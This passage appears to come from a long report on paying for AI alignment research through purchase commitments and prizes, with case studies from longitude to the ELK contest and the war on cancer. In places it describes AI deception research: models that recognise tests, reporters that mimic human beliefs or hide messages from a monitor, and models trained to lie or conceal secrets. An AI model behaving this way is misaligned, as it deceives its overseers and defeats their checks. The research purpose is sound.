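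An uncertainty discount would not solve this. If a buyer overestimates removal at some sites and underestimates it at others, the errors partly cancel out, and 66 tons of actual removal are still worth having. But an alignment method with a 66 percent chance of being sound does not make a system two-thirds safe. The distinction between ton mode and exploration mode is more useful. A funder could pay for promising but unproven methods on the condition that no developer cites the payment as evidence that a system is safe to deploy.

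### What an alignment AMC would buy

The pneumococcal AMC had customers in 73 countries and a forecast of the doses they would need, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems. Once a start-up had invested in developing a safety tool for them, each company could demand a low price or build its own version. A promise from a government or foundation to top up the price could make the investment worthwhile.

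The argument is strongest for evaluation services. Skilled evaluators are scarce, and a firm must recruit and train them before it knows how much work it will get. A sponsor could copy the pneumococcal rule and divide a fund among evaluation firms according to the number of audits they promised to supply each year. The contract could require each firm to find a certain share of the faults planted in test models by an independent team, with a limit on false alarms. It could also include Frontier's rules on conflicts of interest, so that developers did not choose their own auditors. The sponsor could check that firms met these terms, but even competent audits would not prove that the audited models were aligned.

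Secure hardware also suits an AMC. Delaney, in *AI safety prizes*, suggests an AMC for a set number of devices that would make a data centre "inference-only", able to run AI models but not train them. A specification could cap the price and loss of speed, and require that hired attackers fail to train a model on the protected machines. The attackers might still miss a weakness, but the device would not recognise the test and behave better as a result. *AI safety prizes* considers such technology the most promising category because people can describe their needs in technical detail. Delaney is pessimistic about doing the same for a solution to alignment, or even for part of one.

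Governments already make similar promises for ordinary AI hardware. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* includes a £150 million advance commitment to buy novel chips. Officials can measure a chip's speed and power use, and staff at the computing centre that receives it will soon find out whether it works.

A sound alignment method also differs from a vaccine or a chip because every developer could copy it once someone had found and explained it, so there would be few units to subsidise and no factory to build. A sponsor could pay for each model trained with the method, but this would reward wide use of a method that might be unsound. A single payment for the discovery would avoid this problem, but it would effectively be a prize.

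### Proposals so far

Nobody appears to have published a full design for an AMC that would buy alignment. The idea of "AI safety credits", modelled on carbon credits, has gone no further than a comment under *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*. The commenter said that a group was thinking about the idea and invited others to help, but did not define a credit. A buyer can add up the tons of carbon dioxide that different teams remove, but alignment research has no comparable unit.

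*Safe AI Made in the EU* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2024), from the German economic research institute ZEW, is the most detailed related proposal. It would have the European Union pay developers for reaching safety milestones. The first developer whose model reached a milestone would receive a fixed reward, and the others could compete for the next. One measure might be how often a model answers factual questions correctly. Outside testers would try to make the models misbehave, and developers would also have to keep their models useful. The plan is closer to a series of prizes than to an AMC, which Rehse and colleagues compare it to, because the EU would not promise to buy any quantity of a product.

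Rehse and colleagues give a detailed method for setting the reward. Officials would ask a random sample of registered developers for the smallest reward that would make them compete and the most they would pay for advanced chips. Each developer would then be offered chips at the price named by another developer that had asked for a similar reward. Developers who need larger rewards probably have bigger plans and value chips more highly, so a developer that exaggerated its needs would probably be offered chips at too high a price. The researchers admit that developers might misunderstand the scheme or collude.

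This could help a sponsor decide how much to pay, but the choice of what to pay for is less convincing. Ren and colleagues found that scores on a test of truthfulness were closely correlated with general capability, so the EU might reward improvements that developers would have made anyway. Rehse and colleagues answer doubts about measurement by arguing that imperfect measures have been good enough to guide huge investments in AI capabilities. But investors soon hear from customers if a model is less capable than its scores suggested, whereas a hidden fault in alignment might not show until it had caused harm. Rehse and colleagues do recognise that developers may learn to satisfy a measure without making their models safer, and hope that using many different testers will make this harder. *Pulling on AI safety with money*, an essay in favour of pull funding, accepts that competitors would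 be "laser focused on whatever we specify".

### The four properties in vaccines and carbon removal

The sponsors of the pneumococcal vaccine commitment could state their criterion in advance because the product was nearly finished. Frontier could state its goal in advance but had to develop much of the test for meeting it while it was buying. A sponsor of evaluation services or secure hardware could write a usable first specification now and revise it for later contracts, but nobody can yet write one for a solution to alignment.

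Checking a vaccine against the profile was fairly cheap because companies could compare it with a licensed vaccine. In the hypothetical carbon example, measurement costs 2.5 percent of the offered price for direct air capture and 16 percent for enhanced weathering, which is harder to measure and still gives a less certain result.

A useless vaccine would have had little chance of matching the immune response produced by the licensed one. A carbon removal company, even one acting in good faith, could more easily pass its tests without removing all the carbon it claimed, especially in the open ocean. An ineffective alignment method could pass even more easily if the model detected that it was being tested.

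Suppliers accepted the vaccine profile when they signed their contracts, although critics still disputed the price. Frontier had to win acceptance for its standards by consulting outside scientists and deciding which credit issuers to trust. An alignment sponsor would find this harder because researchers who disagree about what alignment means would be unlikely to trust the same issuer.

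## Prize funds, from longitude to alignment

An inducement prize is a reward that a sponsor announces in advance for the first or best solution to a stated problem. A prize suits an easily copied alignment method better than a purchase commitment does, because the sponsor pays once, for the discovery. But with a prize, no health ministry or other customer has to pay part of the price, so more depends on the judges' decision.

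### A watch that met the limit

Sailors in the early eighteenth century could work out their latitude from the sun and stars but had no reliable way to find their longitude. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £10,000 for a method accurate to one degree of longitude, £15,000 for two-thirds of a degree and £20,000 for half a degree. The test was a voyage to the West Indies. The Earth turns one degree every four minutes, so a clock set to the time at its home port would qualify for the top reward if it was less than two minutes wrong on arrival.

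In a 2022 study of alignment prizes, the research group Rethink Priorities cites the longitude rewards as an example of prizes for a problem with a clear "victory state". The accuracy limits were clear, but the law also required the method to be "practicable and useful at sea" and left a board of commissioners to decide what that meant.

John Harrison, a carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking, worked on sea clocks for decades, partly funded by advances from the board. His fourth timekeeper, a large watch now known as H4, lost about five seconds on a voyage to Jamaica in 1761 and 1762. The commissioners suspected luck, and nobody knew Jamaica's longitude well enough to check the result. For a second trial, a voyage to Barbados in 1764, astronomers first established the island's longitude by observing Jupiter's moons. H4 was wrong by 39 seconds, about a third of the error allowed for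 the top reward.

The commissioners accepted the measurement but doubted that one handmade watch was a practicable method. In 1765 Parliament changed the terms so that Harrison would get half of the £20,000 once he explained how the watch worked, and the other half once other people could make watches like it. He was in his seventies and thought this was unjust, especially because astronomers on the board favoured a rival method based on the position of the Moon. Another watchmaker, Larcum Kendall, finished a copy in 1769. Parliament paid Harrison £8,750 in 1773, but the board never gave him the full reward.

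Harrison had a good case, because he had passed the stated test and then faced new conditions, another instance of the hold-up problem. But the commissioners had a point, since a navy could not navigate with a single watch. An alignment prize could easily lead to the same dispute. Judges might agree that a method had removed a fault from one model, then argue with the winner for years about whether other developers could use it on theirs.

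### Netflix's exact target

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10 percent more accurately than its own system. It published about 100 million ratings from 480,000 customers, on a scale of one to five stars. The measure was root mean squared error. For *n* predictions *p* and true ratings *r*, this is

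√( Σ(*p* − *r*)² / *n* ),

so large mistakes count for much more than small ones. Netflix's own system scored 0.9525, and a winner needed 0.8572 or less.

Netflix made the test hard to cheat. Teams predicted about 2.8 million ratings that they could not see. Netflix told them their score on half and kept the other half for choosing the winner, so a team could not win by adjusting its system to the published scores. In July 2009 two teams finished with the same score, 0.8567, and the prize went to the one that had submitted about 20 minutes earlier.

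Netflix never used the whole winning system. It had already adopted two algorithms from a team that won a $50,000 progress prize in 2007. In 2012 its engineers explained that the further gains in accuracy had not seemed worth the work of building the full system, which blended hundreds of models. The business had also shifted toward streaming, where Netflix could learn more from what customers watched than from how they rated films.

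The contest was still worth the money to Netflix, which got two useful algorithms and a great deal of free research. But it scored entries on prediction error, a proxy for helping customers find films they liked, and the last few hundredths of a star in accuracy mattered little. An alignment prize with an equally exact score could likewise produce a winner that barely beats the target by combining many techniques that no developer wants to run. The score could also go out of date sooner, because developers replace their models much faster than Netflix moved from DVDs to streaming.

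### Seven problems and a two-year wait

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous mathematical problems, with no time limit. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, last revised in 2018, sets four conditions. The solution must answer the questions in the official description of the problem, and a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute, or an outlet the institute approves, must publish it. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept the solution. If the institute decides to examine a solution further, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including two experts in the area.

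The institute thus lets other mathematicians do most of the checking. It doesn't accept submissions, because it expects that nobody in the field could miss a plausible solution. If a counterexample shows only that a problem needs rewording, the institute may pay the finder a small award from other funds and keep the $1 million for the reworded problem.

AI is now straining this slow procedure. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier-Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid flow can sometimes "blow up". The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that up to 10,000 agents worked for about 88 hours and that software checked the proof in another 17. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic,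 announced a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven prize problems.

Under the rules, neither proof could earn a prize before late 2028. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute concedes that it wrote the rules when computer checking was much less developed, but says it still wants "rigorous human understanding" as well as correctness. The institute did not need to separate these aims when people had to understand a proof to check it, but now a proof can be known for certain to be correct long before many people understand it.

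The prize money seems to have mattered little. Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, turned down his $1 million because the institute had not also honoured Richard Hamilton, whose work he had built on. OpenAI said it would not claim the Navier-Stokes prize, and Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports an estimate that the computing and electricity cost at least $10 million, ten times the award. But OpenAI set its agents to work on all six remaining Millennium problems, so the institute's list determined which problems it chose even though the prize did not cover the cost.

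The list could do this because each problem on it had an official description that experts had written and accepted. If alignment researchers had a problem stated as precisely as Navier-Stokes, an AI company could put thousands of agents to work on it within days, with or without a prize.

### The AI Alignment Prize

The first series of alignment prizes had no such description. From November 2017 to December 2018, Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran the AI Alignment Prize with money from Paul Christiano. They asked for publicly posted "technical, philosophical and strategic ideas" and chose the winners themselves, joined by Christiano in the first round.

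| Round | Entries | Winners | Minimum promised | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (to December 2017) | Over 40 | 6 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| 2 (to April 2018) | 37 | 5 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| 3 (to June 2018) | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 4 (to December 2018) | 10 | 4 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

AI Alignment Forum's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* gives the total as $50,000, but the payments it lists for the four rounds add up to $60,000. The organisers' announcements confirm the larger figure.

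The judges rewarded work they found useful or interesting, even when they disagreed with it. *Announcement* (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018) reports a $2,000 award to John Maxwell for a post on how AI might learn concepts, though the judges said they "aren't fans" of his overall proposal. This is a reasonable way to encourage discussion, but an entrant could not have worked out from the rules what would win.

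People disagreed about whether the prize produced any new research. Scott Garrabrant won the first round with a classification of the ways a measure can fail once people aim at it. He said the post had sat in his drafts folder for months, about 20 percent written, and that he would probably not have finished it without the prize. Vanessa Kosoy, who won the third round with an outline of her research program, thought she would otherwise have written it much later or not at all. But when Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave first prize in the second round to a 67-page paper, one reader objected that the work was already under way when the contest began. Another replied that if judges paid only for work the prize had caused, every entrant would have to pretend the prize had caused theirs.

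Both winners' accounts suggest that a few thousand dollars can persuade researchers to write up ideas they already have. The prize seems to have done less to encourage new lines of research, which require a much bigger commitment. In the comments on the final announcement, several readers said they had stopped considering an entry because the winners were mostly established researchers who would have done the work anyway. Alexander Turner, who won in the third and fourth rounds, was a partial exception. He had developed his first winning idea in 5 to 10 spare hours a week, while doing coursework and research on designing molecules.

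According to Mowshowitz and Slepnev, the organisers extended the fourth round to five and a half months because entries had fallen, but the number fell again and they closed the prize. One organiser said that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000, and that the main burden of running the prize was the time it took. He expected that offering ten times as much would mostly attract bad entries. Another participant argued that the prize had ended too soon, because people would not spend six months developing an idea unless they trusted that somebody would still be paying at the end.

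### Asking a model what it knows

Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) set a much more definite problem in early 2022. In ARC's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, has learned to forecast what the vault's camera will show. Another, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the video will look normal, but the predictor may still represent the theft internally. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a reporter whose answers would reveal the theft.

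People can reward only answers that look right to them. A reporter that gives what the predictor knows, which ARC calls a direct translator, will score perfectly whenever people can check the answer. So will a human simulator, a reporter that gives what a person watching the video would believe. The two differ only when people are mistaken, which is when the answer matters most. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that correcting the trainers' mistakes doesn't help, because training then doesn't favour the truth over what the questioner believes. ARC also feared that the human simulator might be simpler and faster to compute, so training could favour it.

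Entrants could win a prize from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) without solving ELK. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, they had to describe a training strategy that survived every counterexample ARC had already listed. A counterexample was a description of a possible world in which the strategy would produce a dishonest reporter. A proposal earned at least $5,000 if ARC needed a new counterexample to defeat it. It could earn $50,000 if ARC had not considered it before and it either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. When ARC published a new counterexample during the contest, later entries had to survive that one too.

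The table gives some of the main strategies from Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*.

| Strategy | Why it might favour honesty | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary more | A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same | The reporter invents details at random that fit the video |
| Reward answers that help a second AI with a task | True answers carry useful information | The reporter hides messages in its wording, or in details that people can't check |
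| Require similar situations to get similar answers | A human simulator's answer changes abruptly once a theft becomes too quick for the camera | The predictor's own representation may change abruptly, as a sentence does when someone inserts "not" |
| Penalise the reporter for using many parts of the predictor | The two kinds of reporter need different parts | Predicting what people will believe sometimes takes fewer parts than finding the truth |
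| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | Updating an honest reporter should be easier than replacing it | A stronger predictor may begin to represent the world in a completely new way |

For the second strategy, ARC based its awards on the counterexample needed to defeat each proposal. It gave only an honourable mention to proposals that failed if the reporter hid messages in its wording, which it considered an easy counterexample. Some entrants blocked this by stripping out the wording or by checking answers against each other. To defeat those versions, ARC had to assume that the reporter could encode messages in its choice among possible worlds, for example in what it said was happening on the far side of the Moon. ARC counted this as a substantial new assumption and awarded those proposals prizes.

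ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. ARC was pleased with the quality, but most entries explored approaches it had already considered, and it said it had underestimated how similar the proposals would be. It also admitted making many "fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and it did not have time to correct its mistakes.

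As a success criterion, this was far better than asking for good ideas. Entrants could test a proposal against the list before submitting it, and rejected entrants could learn specifically why their ideas failed. But the criterion could still err in both directions. Someone might later think of a possible world in which a proposal that passed the list would fail, and a rejected proposal might work well in the real world. ARC acknowledged that its worst cases might never occur in practice. It also said plainly that winning a prize did not mean solving the problem, which reduced the risk of false success.

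### What became of the ideas

Work on the problem continued after the prize, but none of the winning strategies appears to have become a standard method for training models. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) moved from choosing between reporters to the more mathematical question of how to estimate what a network will do by reasoning about its structure. Later in 2022, ARC published a paper on formalising one kind of reasoning this would need, and described the question as central to its approach to ELK.

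Other researchers turned ELK into experiments on real language models. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reviews this work, including a study in which researchers trained models to give wrong answers in certain circumstances, then recovered the right ones with simple probes of the models' internal activity. In another approach, researchers train a second model to translate such activity into text. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. They then measured which techniques helped an auditor guess the secret. In every setting, the best technique was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model complete it.

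The researchers planted the secret in these experiments, so there is a known right answer, which the ELK contest lacked. The experiments are also easier than the original problem, because a person can understand the user's gender once the model reveals it, whereas ARC worried about knowledge that people could not work out or check.

At least one idea that ARC rejected resembles a proposal in current research. Some entrants suggested training the reporter on labels from increasingly careful judges, each marked with its level of care, and then asking it to answer as a far better judge would. ARC objected that the model might behave badly at a level of care it had never seen. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a similar scheme, in which a model trains under several qualities of oversight and then aims at an ideal evaluator once deployed. Researchers can now test such schemes on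 models, whereas ARC could only argue about them, but a good result on today's models would not remove ARC's objection.

ARC also wanted the contest to bring people into the field, and some winners later worked in it. Sam Marks, who received $20,000 in the first round of awards, became a researcher at Anthropic and one of Cywiński's co-authors. Jacob Hilton, another winner, later joined ARC. They might have taken these jobs anyway, but if the contest influenced even a few such decisions, its effect on careers could be worth more than the proposals.

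### Later contests

In 2023 the foundation Open Philanthropy held an essay contest on when transformative AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be. It received 135 entries and awarded six prizes totalling $225,000. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, said the organisers could "easily imagine" a different panel reasonably choosing different winners. The foundation could fairly rely on its own judges because it had asked for arguments that might change its own views, but a funder seeking a method that others will depend on could not fairly do the same.

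Several contests in 2026 have scored entries rather than asking for essays. In Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), teams build lie detectors and test them on language models that the organisers have induced to lie in different ways. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), on understanding how models work internally, accepted entries until 25 October, with a workshop planned for 11 December.

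The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also run a scored contest, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. Teams receive the weights of a randomly generated neural network and estimate its behaviour within a fixed computing budget. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, justifies it on safety grounds. A capable AI system is unlikely to fall for an obvious trap, so running it on many inputs may never reveal whether it would undermine human control in an unusual situation, but a method that reasons from the weights might.

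The total prize pool was more than $150,000, and entries closed on 17 October. As well as using scores, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set aside $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second for the method that, in its opinion, most improves understanding. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC says it is less interested in methods that depend heavily on finely tuned constants or on opaque code optimised by a language model. Such methods could well top the leaderboard, much as a blend of hundreds of models won the Netflix Prize. Computing outside the official measuring tool counted against a team's budget in the first phase and was forbidden in the second.

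A funder can check these results far more easily than the ELK entries, but each contest is further from the question people want answered. A model that lies because an organiser told it to may differ from one that lies without being told to, and a random network has no aims. The results will still be useful if methods that do well in these contests also work on trained models, which somebody will have to test separately.

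### A billion-dollar prize

By autumn 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then a leading funder of AI safety work, had tentatively expressed interest in a far larger prize of about $1 billion. Rethink Priorities studied that autumn how much research such a prize would buy.

It estimated that people had spent a million hours on P versus NP, one of the Millennium problems, and multiplied by seven to get 7 million hours for the whole set. Its middle estimate was that an alignment prize would attract one-fortieth as much work, or 175,000 hours, and it gave a 5 percent chance that the prize would attract a quarter as much. It put all the work on AI safety up to then at about 3.1 million hours. Dividing the prize by the hours it attracts gives the cost per hour.

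| Outcome | Hours of research | $1 billion prize | $100 million prize, same hours | $100 million prize, 80% of the hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle case | 175,000 | $5,700 | $570 | $710 |
| 5 percent chance | 1,750,000 | $570 | $57 | $71 |

The author called $5,700 an hour "rather extortionate" at first glance. But the table divides the full prize by the hours, and the sponsor pays only if somebody wins. If the chance of a win were one in ten, the expected cost in the middle case would be about $570 an hour, plus the cost of running the contest. The study notes that a sponsor might keep its money but warns that an unclaimed prize could harm the reputation of a young field. An hourly rate is also a poor guide to value, because whether the prize is worth paying depends on whether the question is really worth $1 billion, not on how many hours it takes to answer.

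The study's main finding is that nobody has such a question. It quotes examples that another funder proposed, such as fully explaining the workings of a neural network the size of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition system from 2014. A team could probably tell whether it had done this, but the explanation might help little with the far larger models companies now build. The study recommends waiting for a question that nearly all alignment researchers accept, that the intended entrants like, and that a committed sceptic has tried to find flaws in. It also calls for a result that clearly "worked" or "didn't", since outsiders would not devote years to winning the approval of five researchers.

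He said he had spent about 16 hours on the study, had no experience with prizes and was not closely familiar with technical alignment research. Later comments made him somewhat less favourable to an alignment prize, particularly the point that mathematicians pursue the Millennium problems largely for prestige, which an alignment prize would not have at first. The funding situation had also changed by the time the study came out. The hourly figures are therefore little more than illustrations, but the finding about the missing question does not depend on them. OpenAI's decision to spend ten times the Navier-Stokes prize on a problem whose prize it did not intend to claim gives that finding some further support.

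### Outsiders, unpaid work and the right question

A prize appeals to sponsors who don't know who is likely to succeed. No committee in 1714 would have picked Harrison, who was then a young carpenter. Alignment researchers have hoped that outsiders would surprise them too, but outsiders who entered the ELK contest mostly reached ideas that ARC already had. One contest is too little evidence to dismiss outsiders, especially since entrants had only a few weeks. Outsiders probably do better on a problem they can study without first adopting a research group's assumptions, as entrants to the Netflix Prize could.

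Paying only for results is harder in alignment than it sounds. ARC paid $274,000 without getting a solution, though it had never made the money conditional on one. The AI Alignment Prize also paid out in every round. In effect, both gave researchers small grants for work they had already done. That may be a good use of money, since a finished post is easier to judge than a proposal, but it gives up the main financial advantage of pull funding.

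A prize can also last much longer than a grant. Clay's offer has stood for a quarter of a century, and the institute owes no prize money for a problem until somebody solves it. Prizes for mathematical questions about alignment could last as long, because a theorem doesn't go out of date, whereas a target tied to a particular AI model might be obsolete within a year.

Losing entrants bear most of the cost of a prize contest. Of the 197 ELK proposals, 141 earned nothing. That is tolerable when an entry takes a few days and teaches the entrant something, but few people can afford to work for years on a large prize without a salary. Harrison needed advances from the board, and the agents that solved Navier-Stokes used computing that few entrants could have bought. Rethink Priorities itself suggests that high salaries for alignment researchers might be a better use of the money, because they pay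 for full-time work.

AI agents make it harder to judge entries by opinion. They can write a plausible proposal in minutes, and ARC already struggled to judge 197 entries consistently, most of them presumably written by people. If agents learn to satisfy reviewers, as Bowkis and colleagues fear, a panel of experts could award a prize to a persuasive mistake. A contest with a reliable automatic test could accept any number of entries from agents, so sponsors have a growing reason to prefer questions that can be tested this way. That preference is also a reason to expect more well-posed questions of little importance, so a sponsor should decide beforehand what it would do differently if somebody answered its question.

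### Six prizes and four properties

| Prize | Stated in advance | Cheap to check | Hard to pass without solving the problem | Accepted by funder and researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude | Accuracy, but not usefulness | Fairly, with two long voyages | Yes for accuracy | No, for years |
| Netflix | Yes | Yes | Yes for predicting ratings, less so for pleasing customers | Yes |
| Millennium | Yes | Correctness now is, but general acceptance takes years | Yes | Mostly, apart from disputes over credit |
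| AI Alignment Prize | No | Took more time than the organisers wanted to give | No fixed problem to solve | Mostly |
| ELK | Partly | Fairly, with some inconsistency | No, as ARC itself made clear | Mostly |
| White-box estimation | Yes for the scores | Yes | Yes for random networks, unknown for trained models | Partly, since ARC also judges by opinion |

The criteria are strongest for the prizes least related to alignment. Netflix and Clay could state exactly what they wanted, and Clay could also rely on the long-established mathematics profession to judge proposed solutions. The two prizes directly about alignment relied on a few judges. ARC came closest to a public standard by publishing the objections an answer had to overcome.

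A sponsor could build on that method by paying researchers to keep a public list of counterexamples and planted test cases. It could also offer rewards for additions to the list and for proposals that survive it, and raise a proposal's reward the longer it lasts. Paying researchers to keep the list would be push funding, and it would have to start before a large prize could do any good.

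## Crash programs without an agreed finish: cancer, the brain and machine intelligence

A prize sponsor has to decide what counts as winning, but a government can spend a billion dollars on research without defining success. The United States set out in 1971 to conquer cancer, DARPA set out in 1983 to build intelligent machines, and the European Union began paying scientists in 2013 to simulate the human brain. All three programs relied mainly on push funding.

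| Program | Announced aim | Money | Main measures of progress | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cancer program, from 1971 | Conquer cancer | About $1.6 billion authorised for the first three years | Five-year survival and death rates | No general cure, but the death rate has fallen since 1991 |
| Human Brain Project, 2013–2023 | Simulate the human brain | €1 billion promised, €607 million received | Use of its research platform, data, publications | No whole-brain simulation, but a brain atlas and shared tools |
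| Strategic Computing, 1983–1993 | Machine intelligence | $1.0 billion | Scheduled demonstrations, later computing speed | No general machine intelligence, but faster computers and some useful software |

### The war on cancer

By 1971 American politicians in both parties believed that enough money could cure cancer, according to TIME's *The Politics of Cancer*. A special commission had proposed spending $6 billion over ten years through a new agency modelled on NASA. President Nixon asked Congress to add $100 million to an annual research budget of $232 million. A congressional resolution had set 1976, the country's bicentennial, as the date for conquering cancer.

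Many scientists objected that they did not know enough. Sol Spiegelman, a researcher at Columbia University, compared the effort to attempting a moon landing "without knowing Newton's laws of motion". The builders of the atomic bomb understood fission before they began, but nobody had a comparable theory of cancer, or the standard technical core that the Sarewitz-Nelson rules require. Craig Thompson, then head of Memorial Sloan Kettering, a large New York cancer hospital, makes the same point about the 2016 "Cancer Moonshot" in the hospital's *Mission Possible?*. He says NASA already had the physics, so its task was mainly engineering.

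The objectors won part of the argument, as the National Cancer Act of December 1971 kept the National Cancer Institute inside the National Institutes of Health, where basic research had strong defenders. But the institute's budget requests now went straight to the president, and critics still disliked the five-year plan that followed. In 1973 TIME reported that many doctors doubted whether any massive, single-minded effort could defeat cancer.

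The institute funded targeted work largely through contracts, in which officials specified what they wanted, and basic research largely through grants, for which scientists proposed their own questions. Spending on both grew. The best-known targeted effort was a search for viruses that cause human cancer, which took roughly a tenth of the institute's budget in the early 1970s. Its leaders hoped to make vaccines, but most human cancers turned out to have other causes. In 1974 a review committee under the biologist Norton Zinder concluded that the virus program had begun before anyone knew enough to direct it. The committee also complained that a small circle of scientists controlled the contracts and received some of them.

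Yet the same program helped scientists discover oncogenes, genes that can make a cell cancerous when they mutate or become too active. In 1976 researchers in San Francisco showed that a cancer gene in a chicken virus had come from a normal gene in healthy birds. In a statement published by the Cancer History Project, Frank Rauscher, who directed the institute from 1972 to 1976, calls identifying oncogenes perhaps one of the program's most important legacies. He was defending his own record, but few biologists would disagree on this point. Simply dividing the budget into targeted and basic research would miss this result, because it came from work that officials funded while looking for something else.

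### Counting survivors and counting deaths

In a January 1975 article reprinted in The Cancer Letter's *A document in perspective*, Rauscher said the program aimed to reduce the incidence of cancer and the illness and death it caused. All three can be measured, but they change slowly. Rauscher also liked to cite five-year survival, which had risen from about one patient in five in the 1930s to one in three. The journalist David Rorvik accused the institute of using such claims to suggest steady progress and keep its funding. He quoted James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who called the whole program a "sham".

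Five-year survival is a surrogate measure, and doctors can improve it without helping anyone. Suppose a man will die of cancer at 70 whatever his doctors do. He doesn't count as a five-year survivor if they diagnose it when he is 67, but he does if a new test finds it when he is 64, even though he dies at the same age.

Death rates avoid this error. The age-adjusted American cancer death rate rose from about 200 per 100,000 people in the early 1970s to 215 in 1991. In 1986 the statistician John Bailar and his colleague Elaine Smith concluded from the rising rate that the country was losing the war on cancer. The rate began to fall after 1991, and by 2022 it was about a third below its peak.

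Much of the rise and fall followed cigarette smoking, with a delay of decades. In 2024 researchers led by the National Cancer Institute estimated that prevention and screening accounted for about 80 percent of the deaths Americans had avoided since 1975 from five common cancers, including lung and breast cancer. They attributed most of that share to reduced smoking, and the remaining 20 percent or so to better treatment. The program paid for some of the research behind the screening and the treatments, but the evidence against cigarettes was already strong in 1964, seven years before the act.

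The death rate was therefore a fair test of whether the country was defeating cancer but a poor test of the program. A funder who relied on it might have closed the program too early in 1986, or credited it in 2022 with gains that came from millions of people quitting smoking. Alignment funders could similarly credit the research they paid for with a fall in incidents that happened mostly because companies had restricted what their models could do.

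### The Human Brain Project

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, promised in a 2009 talk that scientists could simulate the brain's 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer within ten years. The European Commission was then looking for "flagship" projects to help European industry catch up in computing. Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* reports that a secret jury of 25 experts, perhaps only one of them a neuroscientist, chose Markram's proposal. Christoph Ebell, who later became the project's executive director, said the prospect of so much money encouraged everyone, including scientists, to promise more and then repeat each other's promises.

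According to *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), the project's original grant proposal aimed to build computing infrastructure for brain researchers and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". Anyone could check whether the infrastructure existed, but neuroscientists disagreed about what the emulation would prove. Critics argued that even an exact simulation might explain nothing about memory or emotion, just as copying a computer atom by atom would not explain its software.

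In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut a large part of the research on cognitive neuroscience, which studies how the brain produces thought and behaviour. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that a network of 18 laboratories then left the project. That July, more than 150 scientists signed an open letter of protest and threatened to boycott the project. The number of signatories later passed 800.

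The project's board set up a mediation committee of 27 scientists. In March 2015 all but two of them sided with the critics on almost every point. The committee found that Markram and two colleagues controlled how the project distributed its money, and that their own research benefited. Markram also sat on all the advisory boards while reporting to them. The committee recommended setting concrete objectives that the project could reach in time, cutting the number of activities, and bringing back cognitive neuroscience. It also wanted the managers to break the simulation into smaller parts, according to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015). A separate review panel appointed by the Commission demanded changes in governance that same month, as Grant reports in *Human Brain Project Reviewed*.

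The Human Brain Project replaced its executive committee with a larger board and followed the scientific recommendations. Over time it put more effort into EBRAINS, an online platform where researchers can find brain data, models and computing power. Of the €607 million it received, €406 million came from the EU and the rest from partners.

In their final assessment, Pipa and colleagues credit the project with more than 3,000 publications, advances in computer chips modelled on neurons, and an atlas with over 200 maps of brain areas. They report that it exceeded nine of its 15 performance indicators, particularly those counting institutions that used or contributed to EBRAINS. They acknowledge that scientists still do not fully understand the brain. The panel was independent, but it wrote for the Commission, which had chosen and funded the project. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* calls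 the conclusion "strongly positive".

Some participants were less impressed. Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist on the project, told Scientific American, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, a theorist who left after signing the protest letter, had expected ten years of work to produce a conceptual breakthrough and saw none. These complaints are compatible with the panel's praise, because the number of users can rise without anyone understanding the brain better.

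The project's work on epilepsy has a much better test of success. Viktor Jirsa and his colleagues build a computer model of each patient's brain from scans and use it to estimate where seizures begin. Their trial recruited 356 people in 11 French hospitals to test whether the models make surgery more successful. Surgeons and patients can recognise success without agreeing on what it means to understand a brain. The panel was still waiting for the trial's results in July 2024.

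### Strategic Computing's driverless vehicle

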